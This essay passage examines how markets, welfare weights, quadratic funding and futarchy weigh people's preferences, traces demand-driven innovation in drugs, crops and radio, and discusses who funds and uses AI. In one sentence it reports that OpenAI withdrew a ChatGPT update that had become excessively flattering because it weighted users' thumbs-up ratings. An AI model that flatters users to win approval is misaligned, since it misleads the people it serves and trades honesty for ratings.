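Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be correct, but they think it is dangerous to rely on one. Estimates of the value of future lives show why. Bostrom has calculated that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth more than saving a billion lives. Anyone who successfully claimed to speak for the unborn could use such numbers to overrule everybody alive. Fear of catastrophe has already weakened democratic control in the United States, where the president alone can order a nuclear attack.

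They propose that citizens' assemblies discuss these risks and that ordinary people approve the policies. They expect voters to reject huge sacrifices for a tiny chance of a better distant future, and to oppose risks that might kill many of the voters themselves. That seems right, but this approach protects future people only when their interests match those of the living. An assembly drawn from the whole world would represent people in Manila much better than a company board does, but it still wouldn't include anyone from future generations.

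### Who could appoint a trustee?

Courts already decide some small matters on behalf of people who have not been born. In England, a judge can approve changes to a family trust for grandchildren who do not exist yet, usually only if the changes would benefit them. The judge gets this power from a law that living people made, and the money in the trust came from somebody who owned it, whereas nobody owns the future in that way or can leave instructions for it.

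Future people cannot appoint a trustee, and a trustee who tried to follow their wishes would have to guess who will exist. It would be easier to justify a trustee who only kept choices open by delaying irreversible steps. The delay would restrict people who are alive now, and they can authorise that themselves, much as voters accept constitutional limits on their government. But as Bostrom and colleagues note, some people alive today may hope that superintelligence will come in time to save their lives, and for them a long delay would be irreversible too.

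A trustee also has to answer to somebody. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to examine new bills. It let the office lapse after one five-year term. Wales has a commissioner who can advise public bodies and review their work but cannot overrule them. If living people can dismiss a trustee, the unborn are protected only as long as the living want them to be, but giving power to a trustee whom nobody can dismiss is itself a kind of lock-in.

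Neither commissioner could have stopped anything in another country. That would take a treaty, and governments have sometimes agreed to give up a technology together. Cremer and Kemp mention American attempts to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such methods and seems to have curtailed further research. No treaty yet gives anyone similar power over superintelligence.

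## How a market weighs people, and designs that would weigh them differently

A market gives no weight to people who are not yet born and very different weights to living people. Economists can calculate these weights if they make some assumptions.

### Fifty times the weight

In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), the economist Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive market ends up where a certain kind of planner would. This planner multiplies each person's wellbeing, or *utility*, by a number and makes the total as large as possible. The number is a *welfare weight*, which is how much one person's gain counts when gains and losses across people are added up. Negishi showed that the planner's result matches the market's when the weights are:

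weight = 1 ÷ marginal utility of money

A person's marginal utility of money is the extra utility she would get from one more dollar. Suppose bread costs $2 a loaf. Each shopper buys bread until another loaf would add no more to her utility than $2 spent on something else. A poor shopper stops while another loaf would still do her a lot of good, because $2 matters a lot to her. A planner who weighted everyone's utility equally would move a loaf from a rich shopper to a poor one. He would leave the bread where it is only if he weighted each shopper's utility in inverse proportion to her marginal utility of money, which would give the rich shopper more weight.

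Economists often put a number on this factor by assuming *logarithmic utility*, which means that doubling anyone's consumption does them the same amount of good. Going from $2,000 to $4,000 a year is then as big an improvement as going from $100,000 to $200,000. An extra dollar adds 1/2,000 of a unit of utility for someone who consumes $2,000 a year, and 1/100,000 for someone who consumes $100,000. Each person's weight is the inverse of that fraction, so it is proportional to their consumption, and the richer person counts 50 times as much.

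These weights, which nobody chose, depend on what people own and can earn before they trade, so redistributing wealth would change them. Mises would say that the rich earned their extra influence by serving consumers, but the weights are calculated the same way however people got their money.

### A holiday planner and a soil test

Suppose engineers could build one of two technologies at the same cost. Technology A is software that plans family holidays, and technology B is a test that shows small farmers which fertiliser their soil needs.

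| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 100 million |
| Yearly consumption of each user | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Worth to each user | $500 | $4 |
| Total worth | $500 million | $400 million |
| Utility added per user | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Total utility added | 5,000 | 200,000 |

Investors would prefer A, because its users would pay more in total. But with logarithmic utility, a small gain raises a person's utility by roughly the gain divided by their consumption, so B adds about 40 times as much utility as A. If everyone voted for the technology they would use, B would win by 100 to 1. The market favours A because multiplying each group's utility gain by its weight gives $500 million for A and $400 million for B.

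Voting would not always do better. If A were a treatment worth $50,000 to each of its users, it would add about twice as much utility as B and still lose the vote by 100 to 1.

The example assumes that neither technology affects anyone else and that sellers can collect the same share of the value from both groups. In practice, it is harder to collect a few dollars each from 100 million farmers, which makes B even less attractive to investors. The example also assumes that investors have to choose between the technologies. If both were profitable and there were plenty of engineers, firms would build both. The choice arises when projects need the same scarce people or machines, or when one technology would rule out the other.

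The figure of 40 depends on assuming logarithmic utility, but the ranking hardly depends on it. B adds more utility as long as a dollar benefits the farmer more than 1.25 times as much as it benefits the holidaymaker.

Defenders of markets can reply that products get cheaper. The first handheld mobile phone on sale in the United States cost $3,995 in 1984, and its rich buyers helped pay for the development of phones that farmers in poor countries now use. This is a good reply when rich and poor people want the same thing. If the holiday planner became almost free and was worth $3.90 to each farmer, it would add as much utility as the soil test, though later. But a farmer who never takes a holiday would gain nothing from the planner, even if it were free.

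### Can anyone compare utility?

Another reply is that the utility figures are meaningless because nobody can compare how much good a dollar does for two different people. The economist Lionel Robbins argued this in 1932, and most economists came to agree, according to Elizabeth Stanton's *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (2010).

The objection applies to the market's weights too. If the holidaymakers felt everything 50 times as intensely as the farmers, a dollar would do equal good for both, and their weights would be equal. So the claim that a richer person counts 50 times as much assumes that people are fairly alike in how intensely they feel things.

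However, an economist who refuses to compare people's welfare cannot recommend A either. Choosing A over B makes the farmers worse off, and choosing B makes the holidaymakers worse off, so neither is a Pareto improvement over the other. Adding up dollars settles the choice only by treating a dollar as equally important to everyone.

In 1939 and 1940, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested getting round this by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers. Here they could, since the holidaymakers could pay the farmers $400 million and still be $100 million ahead. Amartya Sen, whom Stanton quotes, objected that the test is redundant if the winners do pay and unconvincing if they don't. This seems right to me, because if the holidaymakers don't pay, the farmers still don't get a soil test or anything else.

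All this is a problem for people who defend market choice by its results, though not for Nozick.

### Dollar votes in climate models

Stanton's main concern is computer models used to advise governments on how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Many of these models divide the world into regions and find the policy that gives the highest total utility over a century or more. Since a dollar does more good in a poor region, that policy would, without restrictions, also move money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal.

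The modellers wanted their models to give advice about the climate, and thought transfers on that scale were unrealistic. They therefore gave each region a Negishi weight, recalculated for each period, so that a dollar counted the same everywhere. One of them, Alan Manne, wrote that the weights could be interpreted as each region's "dollar voting rights".

Stanton objects that this is a moral judgement, and that most people who use the results have never heard of it. She also finds it inconsistent, because the same models discount climate damage to future people partly on the assumption that those people will be richer. So the models treat a dollar as worth less to richer people when this reduces what the present generation has to spend, but not when it would cost rich countries money. Stanton suggests publishing results with and without the weights, or openly adding up money instead of utility.

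Modellers can rule out transfers without giving the rich more weight. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2025) does this with RICE, one of the best-known climate-economy models. With a single worldwide carbon price, counting everyone equally raised the best price for 2025 by about 15% compared with using Negishi weights, which favour the rich. When rich countries could have higher carbon prices than poor ones, counting everyone equally made total emissions 21% lower than with Negishi weights.

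The effect could have been the opposite, because poor countries suffer more from climate change but also find it harder to pay for cutting emissions. Africa accounts for most of the change in the worldwide price. It has the highest damages and the fastest population growth in the model, and its preferred carbon price is more than double that of the United States.

A 15% change is modest for such unequal weights. Lang proves that equal weights raise the worldwide price only if poorer countries want a higher price than richer ones do. If everyone wanted the same price, the weights would make no difference. A technology that rich and poor people want equally therefore provides a much weaker case against the market than the soil test does.

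### An auction with equal money

The most direct way to change the weights is to give everybody the same amount of money. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who each get an equal number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer sells them everything on the island, adjusting the prices until it all sells and nobody would rather have someone else's purchases. One person may end up with a vineyard and another with a fishing beach, but the first could have bid for the beach.

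Suppose the 101 million people in the earlier example shared their total consumption equally, so that each had about $2,970. If each technology were still worth the same fraction of a user's consumption, the holiday planner would be worth about $15 to each user, or $15 million in all. The soil test would be worth about $6 to each farmer, or $594 million in all. Investors would now prefer the soil test because it would be worth 40 times as much as the planner, which is also the ratio of their utilities.

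Giving everyone equal clamshells to bid with in the auction is not enough for someone who needs expensive medicine. Dworkin therefore asked how much insurance people would buy if they did not know who would be disabled or unable to earn much, and proposed taxes and benefits modeled on that insurance. He accepted inequality that came from people's own choices, so the weight the market gives each person would become unequal again as some people worked harder or took risks that paid off. Children born after the auction would also need a share. Equal money would not get rid of externalities either.

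No country has shared out everything like this, but in 1992 Czechoslovakia did something close to it with its state companies. For about a week's pay, any adult could buy a booklet of 1,000 points to bid for shares. Officials adjusted the prices over several rounds. About 8.5 million people took part. Most of them handed their points to investment funds, some of which promised them ten times their money back, and the funds ended up with roughly 70% of the points. Managers at some funds later stripped companies of their assets. People had started with equal purchasing power, but few had the time or knowledge to use it.

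A smaller American version has lasted much longer. Since 2005 the charity Feeding America has given food banks an invented currency to bid for donated food. Food banks that serve more poor people get more of the currency, and one that already has plenty of potatoes can bid for cereal instead. The food banks bid regularly and know what they need, and the charity keeps topping up their accounts. Ordinary people deciding whether to invest in superintelligence would have none of these advantages.

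### Many small gifts

Some useful things, such as free software, benefit people who never pay for them, so everyone has a reason to leave the paying to others. *Quadratic funding*, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed, tackles this by adding money from a central pool to people's gifts. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

funding = (√gift₁ + √gift₂ + … + √giftₙ)²

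If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and the project gets 100², or $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, and the project gets 10², or $100. The pool adds $9,900 to the many small gifts and nothing to the large one.

The formula makes giving worthwhile because if one of the 100 donors gives an extra cent, the project gets about a dollar more. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) explains that if selfish donors keep adjusting their gifts to one another's, they settle on the amount of funding that produces the greatest total benefit minus the cost.

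However, the proof measures benefits in dollars. If the holidaymakers and the farmers behaved as it assumes, the holiday planner would, other things equal, get more money than the soil test, as it would in a market. Each farmer would give a tiny fraction of a cent, because the pool would supply the rest. Real donors don't calculate like this. If everyone gave 1% of what a technology was worth to them, the soil test would qualify for 80 times as much as the holiday planner. So quadratic funding helps the poor majority here only because donors don't behave as the proof assumes.

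It also works badly when donors care about one another. Suppose one project would benefit two people, and another would benefit one person whose thousands of friends each give a little to help. As the number of friends grows, nearly the whole pool goes to the second project.

Something similar happened at Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding to support free software and other public goods. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed funding rounds, and six said quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects. The team designed a replacement that adds less money to gifts from donors who appear connected. It later handled 89% of Gitcoin's grant-awarding ventures and distributed just over $4 million. The volunteers preferred it, but there were only eight of them, and the designers were evaluating their own work.

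Fake donors are a worse problem, because anyone who can open 100 accounts can turn $100 into $10,000. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, studied the same weakness in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. Some people have proposed giving each member votes equal to the square root of her tokens, so that 10,000 tokens would bring only 100 votes. But a member who split them evenly across 10,000 accounts would have 10,000 votes.

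Bennett and colleagues proved that charging a fee for each account does not stop a rich attacker's votes from growing in proportion to the money spent. They calculated that under a square-root rule, an attacker could win a $300 million vote at the trading platform Uniswap with about $75,000 by splitting the money across many accounts. An honest voter who kept the same money in one account would have about 1/259 of the votes needed. Organisers who want to favour many small voters or donors have to check that they are different people, and no authority can currently do that for the whole world.

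In an October 2025 round, Gitcoin checked donors' identities and did not match gifts of a dollar or less. According to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 64 software projects, and their choices directed $300,000 from the matching pool. For each dollar they gave, they directed about eight dollars of other people's money. The preferences that counted were those of a small group of donors, along with those of the people who supplied the pool and decided which projects were eligible.

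Quadratic funding was by then one of six methods that Gitcoin used at the same time. In *Mapping Problems to Capital*, Gitcoin concluded that quadratic funding alone does not reliably pay for critical work, particularly when the benefits are far off or hard to explain. This weakens the case for using it to fund technologies whose effects could last for centuries.

### Voting on goals and betting on means

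Robin Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes a system of government, also called futarchy, that would separate deciding what people want from deciding how to get it. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. A policy would become law when the betting clearly favoured it.

Suppose a town wants shorter journeys to work and is considering a bridge. In one market, people bet on how long the average journey will take in five years if the town builds the bridge, and a second market takes the same bet for if it doesn't. If the predictions are 25 minutes with the bridge and 30 without, the town builds it and refunds everyone who bet in the second market. People who know something useful can make money by correcting a bad prediction, while those who guess badly lose money and eventually stop betting. Hanson points out that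 betting markets at Hewlett Packard consistently beat the company's official forecasts of its printer sales.

In principle, futarchy gives everybody an equal say in choosing the goal, and rich people have more influence over the means only if they are willing to risk their money. But the result depends heavily on how the representatives define welfare. If they used total utility, well-informed speculators should choose the soil test. Hanson suggests that GDP may be good enough to start with, and that representatives could improve on it by adding measures such as health and inequality. GDP counts every dollar equally, so it would probably favour the holiday planner. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) also raises the worry that a handful of people might settle the details and the values built into them, even if a routine vote approved the result.

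In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues that the bets show how well things tend to go when a town builds a bridge. The town needs to know what the bridge would cause, which may be different.

Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Before the betting closes, everyone learns which kind B is. The organisers then flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund all bets on the other.

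Coin A is the better choice at the start. But if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and anyone who bet on it will get a refund. A bet on B therefore almost never counts unless B always lands heads, so it is worth nearly a dollar. When somebody tried this on the forecasting site Manifold, B's price soon rose to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. In a later test described in the same article, a betting market beat a human player at rock paper scissors by four rounds to three, which could easily have been luck.

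The mistake could be serious with a dangerous technology. Suppose a government will allow a superintelligence only if the final safety tests go well. People betting on what will happen if it goes ahead know their bets will count only if the tests went well, so they will predict a good outcome. An official who skipped the tests because of this prediction would be misreading it, since it assumes the tests went well.

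Hanson accepts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the coin prices are badly biased, but he attributes the bias to information that arrives after people bet and before anyone decides. Governments could avoid it by announcing when they will decide, letting insiders bet, and acting immediately on the final price. If they were unsure when to decide, they could include waiting as one of the options. This seems workable for a bridge, but less so for superintelligence, where rival companies make many decisions over several years and keep much of what they know secret.

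Someone who bet that a policy would do harm in 2100 would have to tie up, for decades, money that could earn interest in a savings account. Nobody could collect on a bet that a technology would kill everyone, so people who expected this would have little reason to bet on it.

So far the trials have mostly involved organisations that run digital currencies. In 2025 one of them, Optimism, let a group of 430 forecasters, betting with play money, and its usual grants council each choose five of 22 projects to fund. The aim was to attract as much money as possible to Optimism's network within 84 days. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, Optimism's report on the trial, says the groups agreed on two projects. The forecasters' other three attracted about $32.5 million more than the council's, mainly because of one project that had fallen one point short of being chosen by the council.

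The forecasters also picked the worst performer, and their predictions were about $200 million too high overall. They lost nothing by exaggerating, and applicants may have tried to boost their own chances. In the comments, someone on the council's side complained that the council had received little more than a list of names, and Optimism answered that it had been free to gather information as usual. With so few projects, it is hard to conclude more than that the forecasters did no worse than the council.

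A trial with real money in July 2025 produced a better forecast. As Geer (2025) reports for the Uniswap Foundation, 29 people traded more than $70,000 to decide which of four lending services should get a $100,000 grant. The winner attracted deposits averaging $207 million, 11.8% more than predicted. But because the winner got the grant, nobody could check the other half of the comparison, the prediction of what would have happened without the grant.

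Real money can also make futarchy harder to manipulate. In the summer of 2026, an attacker proposed that Umbra, a privacy project, hand over $1.57 million, almost all its money. Umbra approves a proposal only if traders expect it to make the project's token worth more. According to Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No*, the attacker spent about $135,000 trying to distort the prices, but other traders profited by pushing the prices back, and the proposal failed. A month earlier, an attacker had taken an estimated $20 million from another organisation, BonkDAO, by buying about $4.4 million of its tokens and winning an ordinary vote in which hardly anyone took part.

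Somebody still has to decide who won each bet. The betting site Polymarket refers disputes to a vote among holders of another digital token, and Fortune (2026) reports that a few large holders often determine the result. A national futarchy would face the same difficulty whenever people disagreed about whether welfare had risen, and the winning side could make a lot of money.

Umbra's system also leaves out the democratic half of Hanson's proposal, because its goal is always a higher token price. In March 2026 traders using the same system decided that another firm, Ranger Finance, should give up its funds, which SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets* puts at $5.04 million. The article also reports that some token holders had accused the firm of misstating its revenue. Ranger later closed, and SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down* (2026) reports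 that losing the money had disrupted its plans for paying staff and suppliers. The traders may have been right about what the tokens were worth, but the staff's jobs counted only as far as they affected the token price.

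## Whose demand has steered innovation, from medicine to AI

If markets weigh people by what they can spend, we would expect inventors to work mainly on the problems of people with money. The history of sleeping sickness fits this prediction. Tsetse flies spread the disease in Africa, and without treatment it almost always kills. *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) describes how doctors in the late 1990s still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic drug that killed roughly one patient in 20. The manufacturer of a safer drug, eflornithine, had stopped making it in 1995 because it earned no profit.

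Eflornithine also turned out to slow the growth of facial hair. American regulators approved a cream for women in 2000, and the following year, under pressure from the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, the drug's owner agreed to supply eflornithine for Africa again. People with sleeping sickness had still needed the drug, but they could not pay enough to sustain its production.

### How far research follows spending

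Testing whether demand steers medical research in general is hard, because a good drug also creates demand for itself. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), avoided this problem by using changes in the ages of Americans. Some kinds of drug mostly serve the young and others the middle-aged, and the size of each age group depends largely on births decades earlier, which new drugs can hardly have caused. Acemoglu and Linn measured how much each age group used each kind of drug, held those patterns fixed, and let only population and incomes change. As the baby boomers aged over 30 years, fewer new drugs arrived for the young and more for the middle-aged.

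A 1% increase in the potential market for a kind of drug led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs of that kind. Part of this surprisingly large effect comes from how the potential market was measured. In another dataset, 1% growth in the potential market went with about 4% growth in actual spending, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in line with spending.

In the simple model behind the study, the rate at which new drugs for a disease appear is:

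new drugs = a × Y − r

In this model, the amount of research companies do on a disease depends on the total income of everyone who has it, the interest rate, how hard the science is, how much profit a firm makes on each sale and what share of their income patients spend on treatment. If the other factors are equal, a million patients on $100,000 a year attract as much research as 50 million on $2,000, because their total income is the same. If that total is small enough, companies do no research on the disease at all.

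Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. They had eleven years of worldwide sales data and used deaths from each class of disease, along with national income, to isolate changes in demand that new drugs had not caused. A 10% larger market led to only about 2.3% more new drugs, and each additional drug required $2.5 billion of extra revenue on average. The response may be weak because companies have already made the easier discoveries, or because competition reduces profits as more firms enter a market.

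The choice of estimate greatly changes how much influence rich patients appear to have over drug development. A disease that attracts 50 times as much spending as another would get 50 times as many new drugs if their number rose in proportion to spending, but only about 2.5 times as many by Dubois and colleagues' estimate. Neither estimate is reliable for such a large gap, because both come from much smaller changes in market size.

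Neither study directly compares rich patients with poor ones. Most of the variation Acemoglu and Linn used came from the number of people in each age group. And in rich countries, insurers and governments pay for many patients' drugs. The economist Amy Finkelstein found that companies ran more vaccine trials after American policy changes such as a 1991 recommendation that all infants get the hepatitis B vaccine and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, would pay for flu vaccinations.

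So voters can redirect research by deciding whose treatment the state will pay for, without choosing any particular drug. This helps only people whose government can afford the treatment.

### Diseases of people who cannot pay

American regulators have approved more than 1,000 new drugs since 2008, and only 13 were for malaria, tuberculosis or neglected diseases, according to Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026). Neglected diseases, such as sleeping sickness and river blindness, mostly affect people too poor to be profitable customers. The count comes from a non-profit that develops such drugs and needs donors, but even a large error would leave these diseases with a small share of approvals.

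The World Health Organization estimates that 1.41 billion people, about one in six, needed treatment or prevention for neglected tropical diseases in 2024, according to KBC's *WHO warns funding cuts threaten gains against neglected tropical diseases*. That share is far larger than the 13 in 1,000 new drugs that were for these diseases, though the two shares need not match, since cheap existing drugs work well against some of the diseases.

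The world spent $4.17 billion on neglected-disease research in 2023, nearly $650 million less than in 2018, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). Johnson & Johnson alone spent about $15 billion on research that year. Spending on neglected diseases fell by nearly $97 million more in 2024, PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* reports. Drug companies cut their own spending on this research from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*.

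This small budget still produces good drugs. In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered acoziborole, which cures sleeping sickness with a single dose of tablets. The company Sanofi developed it with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit that has no laboratory of its own and works with drug companies' scientists and stocks of chemicals. An earlier drug from the same partnership, fexinidazole, shows that useful drugs can sit unused in those stocks. Chemists discovered it in 1978, but nobody was testing it against sleeping sickness when the non-profit searched Sanofi's collection in 2005.

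The patients in Congo did not finance any of this. Impact Global Health found that governments supplied 63% of the money for neglected-disease research in 2023, and that the Gates Foundation supplied 83% of the philanthropic part. In effect, the customers were ministries in rich countries and a foundation in Seattle, with their own priorities. About 90% of what rich countries spent on global health research between 2007 and 2023 went to their own institutions, according to Devex. Peter Beyer, who helps run a non-profit that develops antibiotics, told Swissinfo that members of parliament now want to know how the money will benefit their own population.

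In autumn 2026 a senior official at Germany's research ministry called the non-profit developers "an amazingly good deal". She also told them that funders could no longer promise to keep good ones going, Anderson reports. The sleeping sickness initiative had already cut its research spending by 23% in 2025. It had 15 drug companies as partners in 2015 and now has five.

### Five patents for an African pest

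Crop research allows a more direct comparison, because the insects that eat maize differ from place to place. The European maize borer and the maize rootworm do most of the damage in the United States and western Europe, while the maize stalk borer is a major threat in much of sub-Saharan Africa. The economist Jacob Moscona searched patent records and found 5,334 biotechnology patents related to the two rich-country pests and five related to the African one (*Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, Harvard University, 2021).

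Moscona and Karthik Sastry then recorded, for crops around the world, which pests and diseases were present in each country and how much these differed from those in the countries that do most of the research. They compared different crops within the same country, so bad roads or a bad government could not explain the result. Crops whose pests differed more from those in the leading research countries were less likely to receive new technology, and farmers produced less of them. Moscona and Sastry estimate in *Inappropriate Technology* that this mismatch explains 15–20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries.

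African farmers' lack of money is probably only part of the reason. Scientists tend to study the insects in nearby fields, whoever funds them, and the United States accounts for a quarter of the world's research investment, while Africa and South Asia together account for 3.6%. Indian farmers stand to gain more than farmers in much of Africa from seeds that American companies develop for Americans, because India's pests are more like America's.

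Funding from outside the market can change the direction of innovation. In the Green Revolution, which began in the mid-twentieth century, foundations and public institutes paid scientists to breed wheat and rice for tropical countries. The research therefore did not depend on farmers there outspending farmers in richer places such as Iowa.

### Cheaper organic spinach

The same thing can happen inside one rich country. In 2004 organic spinach cost American shoppers 60% more than ordinary spinach, and by 2015 it cost 7% more. Sales of organic food grew by 11.2% a year, compared with 2.8% for food in general, because well-off households were buying more of it. As more producers competed for those households, prices came down.

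Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, studied this pattern in American shops, using records from about 50,000 households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases. Between 2004 and 2015, prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth, which adds up to more than 7% over the period. The gap grew to 0.88 points a year when he included the benefit of having new products to choose from. Across everything households buy, including rent and health care, the gap was smaller, at 0.37 points a year.

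Cheaper products also attract buyers, so Jaravel had to show that demand was driving prices rather than the reverse. Like Acemoglu and Linn, he used changes in population. Older people, graduates and Texans, for example, shop differently from other groups, and some groups grow faster than others. When such changes made demand for a product grow one percentage point faster, its price rose 0.42 points more slowly. He calculates that more than half of the difference in inflation came from companies pursuing the growing demand of richer households.

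The American government adjusts food stamps, which help poor families buy groceries, in line with average food prices. Cheaper organic food held down that average and, as a side effect, the value of food stamps, even though most recipients do not buy organic food.

Jaravel found that companies introduced more new products where demand was growing faster, and fewer in markets that were large but stagnant. American companies in those years introduced more products for rich households because those households' incomes were growing faster. They would presumably have done the same for poorer households if poorer households' spending had grown faster.

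### Listeners who pay nothing

People's influence in a market depends on how many others share their tastes, as well as on their money. Mises thought that buying served minorities better than voting because publishers print lyric poetry for the few, but there must still be enough poetry readers to pay for the printing. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, mentions someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food and will get it only if enough other people there want it too.

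Waldfogel also shows how newcomers can take away something that others already have. Suppose a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people in a town eat only apples, and five others prefer bananas but will buy apples if there are no bananas, so the town can support an apple seller. Then five people who eat only bananas move in. A banana seller opens and attracts the newcomers and the five residents who prefer bananas, leaving the apple seller with too few customers to stay open. The people who eat only apples lose their supply, even though they have as much money as before and nobody has voted against them.

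Waldfogel tested this by comparing 246 American radio markets in 1997. Black and white listeners liked very different stations. Cities with more black residents had more stations aimed at black listeners, and a larger share of those residents listened to the radio. A larger white population did not help black listeners and may have reduced their choice.

In *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014) inferred the welfare weights that would justify the radio stations on the air. Under those weights, a white listener counted two to three times as much as a black listener, and a non-Hispanic listener 1.5 to two times as much as a Hispanic one.

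Radio is free to hear, so these listeners were not being priced out. A station costs as much to run for a small audience as for a large one, and advertisers have to cover that cost. Waldfogel expected satellites and the internet to help by combining scattered minorities into one large audience, and for music they clearly have. Someone in Fargo who loves Afghan music can now hear as much of it as someone in Kabul, but an Afghan restaurant there would still need enough local customers.

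### What reaches poor people later

The economist Joseph Schumpeter would have found much of this evidence one-sided. Queens had always had silk stockings, he wrote, and capitalism's achievement was to bring them within reach of factory girls. HIV drugs came within more people's reach too. When an effective combination appeared in 1996, a year's treatment cost over $10,000. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered generic versions for $350. Generic competition has also made hepatitis C treatment cheaper. In Malaysia, one non-profit's drug first sold for less than $300, when a patented alternative cost $11,000.

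The world has made progress even against diseases that only poor people get, though the number of new drugs alone doesn't show it. The number of people who need help with neglected tropical diseases has fallen by 36% since 2010, and cases of sleeping sickness have fallen by 98% since 1999, according to KBC's report.

But getting a product eventually is different from having a say in which products companies develop. HIV drugs reached Africa because rich countries had HIV too, and millions of Africans died in the years before prices fell. If the virus had stayed in Africa, companies might never have developed the drugs that Cipla copied.

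In 2000 American regulators approved a vaccine for infants against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. It covered seven types of the bacterium but left out two that caused a lot of disease in Africa and Asia. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise vaccines for poor countries, on condition that they covered those two types as well. Companies were already developing broader vaccines, so the donors' main contribution was probably to get many more doses made for poor countries.

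Mobile phones are evidence that poor customers can also shape a product. Nokia designed its 1100 model, released in 2003, for people in developing countries. The phone had a keypad that kept out dust and a built-in torch for places without reliable electricity, and Nokia sold about 250 million. In 2007, the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which let people without bank accounts send money by text message. The British government had paid nearly £1 million towards its trial.

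A phone company can earn a little from each of many people. It could also add a torch cheaply because richer customers had already paid to develop the technology it started from. A drug for sleeping sickness has far fewer possible buyers, and the only version for richer customers that a company could start from is the face cream.

### Who pays for AI

People in Lagos can use a free chatbot on the day it comes out in San Francisco, so it seems to be the opposite of a neglected drug, although someone still has to pay for it.

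In February 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta forecast that they would spend a combined total of about $650 billion that year on buildings and equipment, largely data centres and chips. They later raised their forecasts, but even the original figure was more than 150 times what the world spent on neglected-disease research in 2023. OpenAI, which makes the most popular chatbot, took in about $13 billion in 2025. So current AI customers are paying for only a small part of the construction, and most of it is a bet on what customers will pay for later.

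Much of the money for AI comes from older businesses. Someone who bought running shoes through an Instagram advertisement in 2019 helped to fund Meta's data centres, although she was choosing shoes, not AI. Even Meta's other shareholders have limited influence over how it spends its profits, because Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes while owning only about 13% of the shares.

Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, while consumers provided about 70% of OpenAI's, the Financial Times reported in October 2025. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a subscription. That works out to 40 million people paying about $9 billion a year, or nearly $230 each, while the other 760 million paid nothing. For someone who lives on $2,000 a year, $230 is more than a tenth of their income.

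Free users have some influence over AI products because companies learn from their conversations and ratings, though companies sometimes rely on this feedback too much. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and explained that it had given weight to thumbs-up ratings, which users could give without paying. OpenAI has also tried to attract poorer customers by selling a subscription in India for about $5 a month and then offering it free for a year.

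In early 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to some US users on its free and cheaper plans. Advertising could lead chatbot companies to give some users' preferences more weight than others', as Berry and colleagues found in radio, because advertisers will pay more to reach people who have more to spend. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada, and less than $6 per user in Asia and the Pacific. If chatbots came to depend on advertising, companies would have more reason to please a free user in the United States than one in Indonesia.

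### Who uses it, and for what

Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the global South. The gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year. Microsoft's researchers found that people used it less in countries whose main languages are rare online, even after accounting for income, a pattern that resembles the problem Waldfogel describes in Fargo.

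Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found in September 2025 that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use per person. On that pattern, people in a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much. Claude use is a poor guide to AI use worldwide, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia and unusually many of its users are programmers. ChatGPT has far more users, and a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities found that by May of that year its use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a much lower starting point.

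This is much better than the record for medicines, partly because one AI model can do many different jobs. A farmer in Malawi can learn how to keep weevils out of her maize from a model that a company trained for programmers in California, whereas a cholesterol drug does nothing for malaria.

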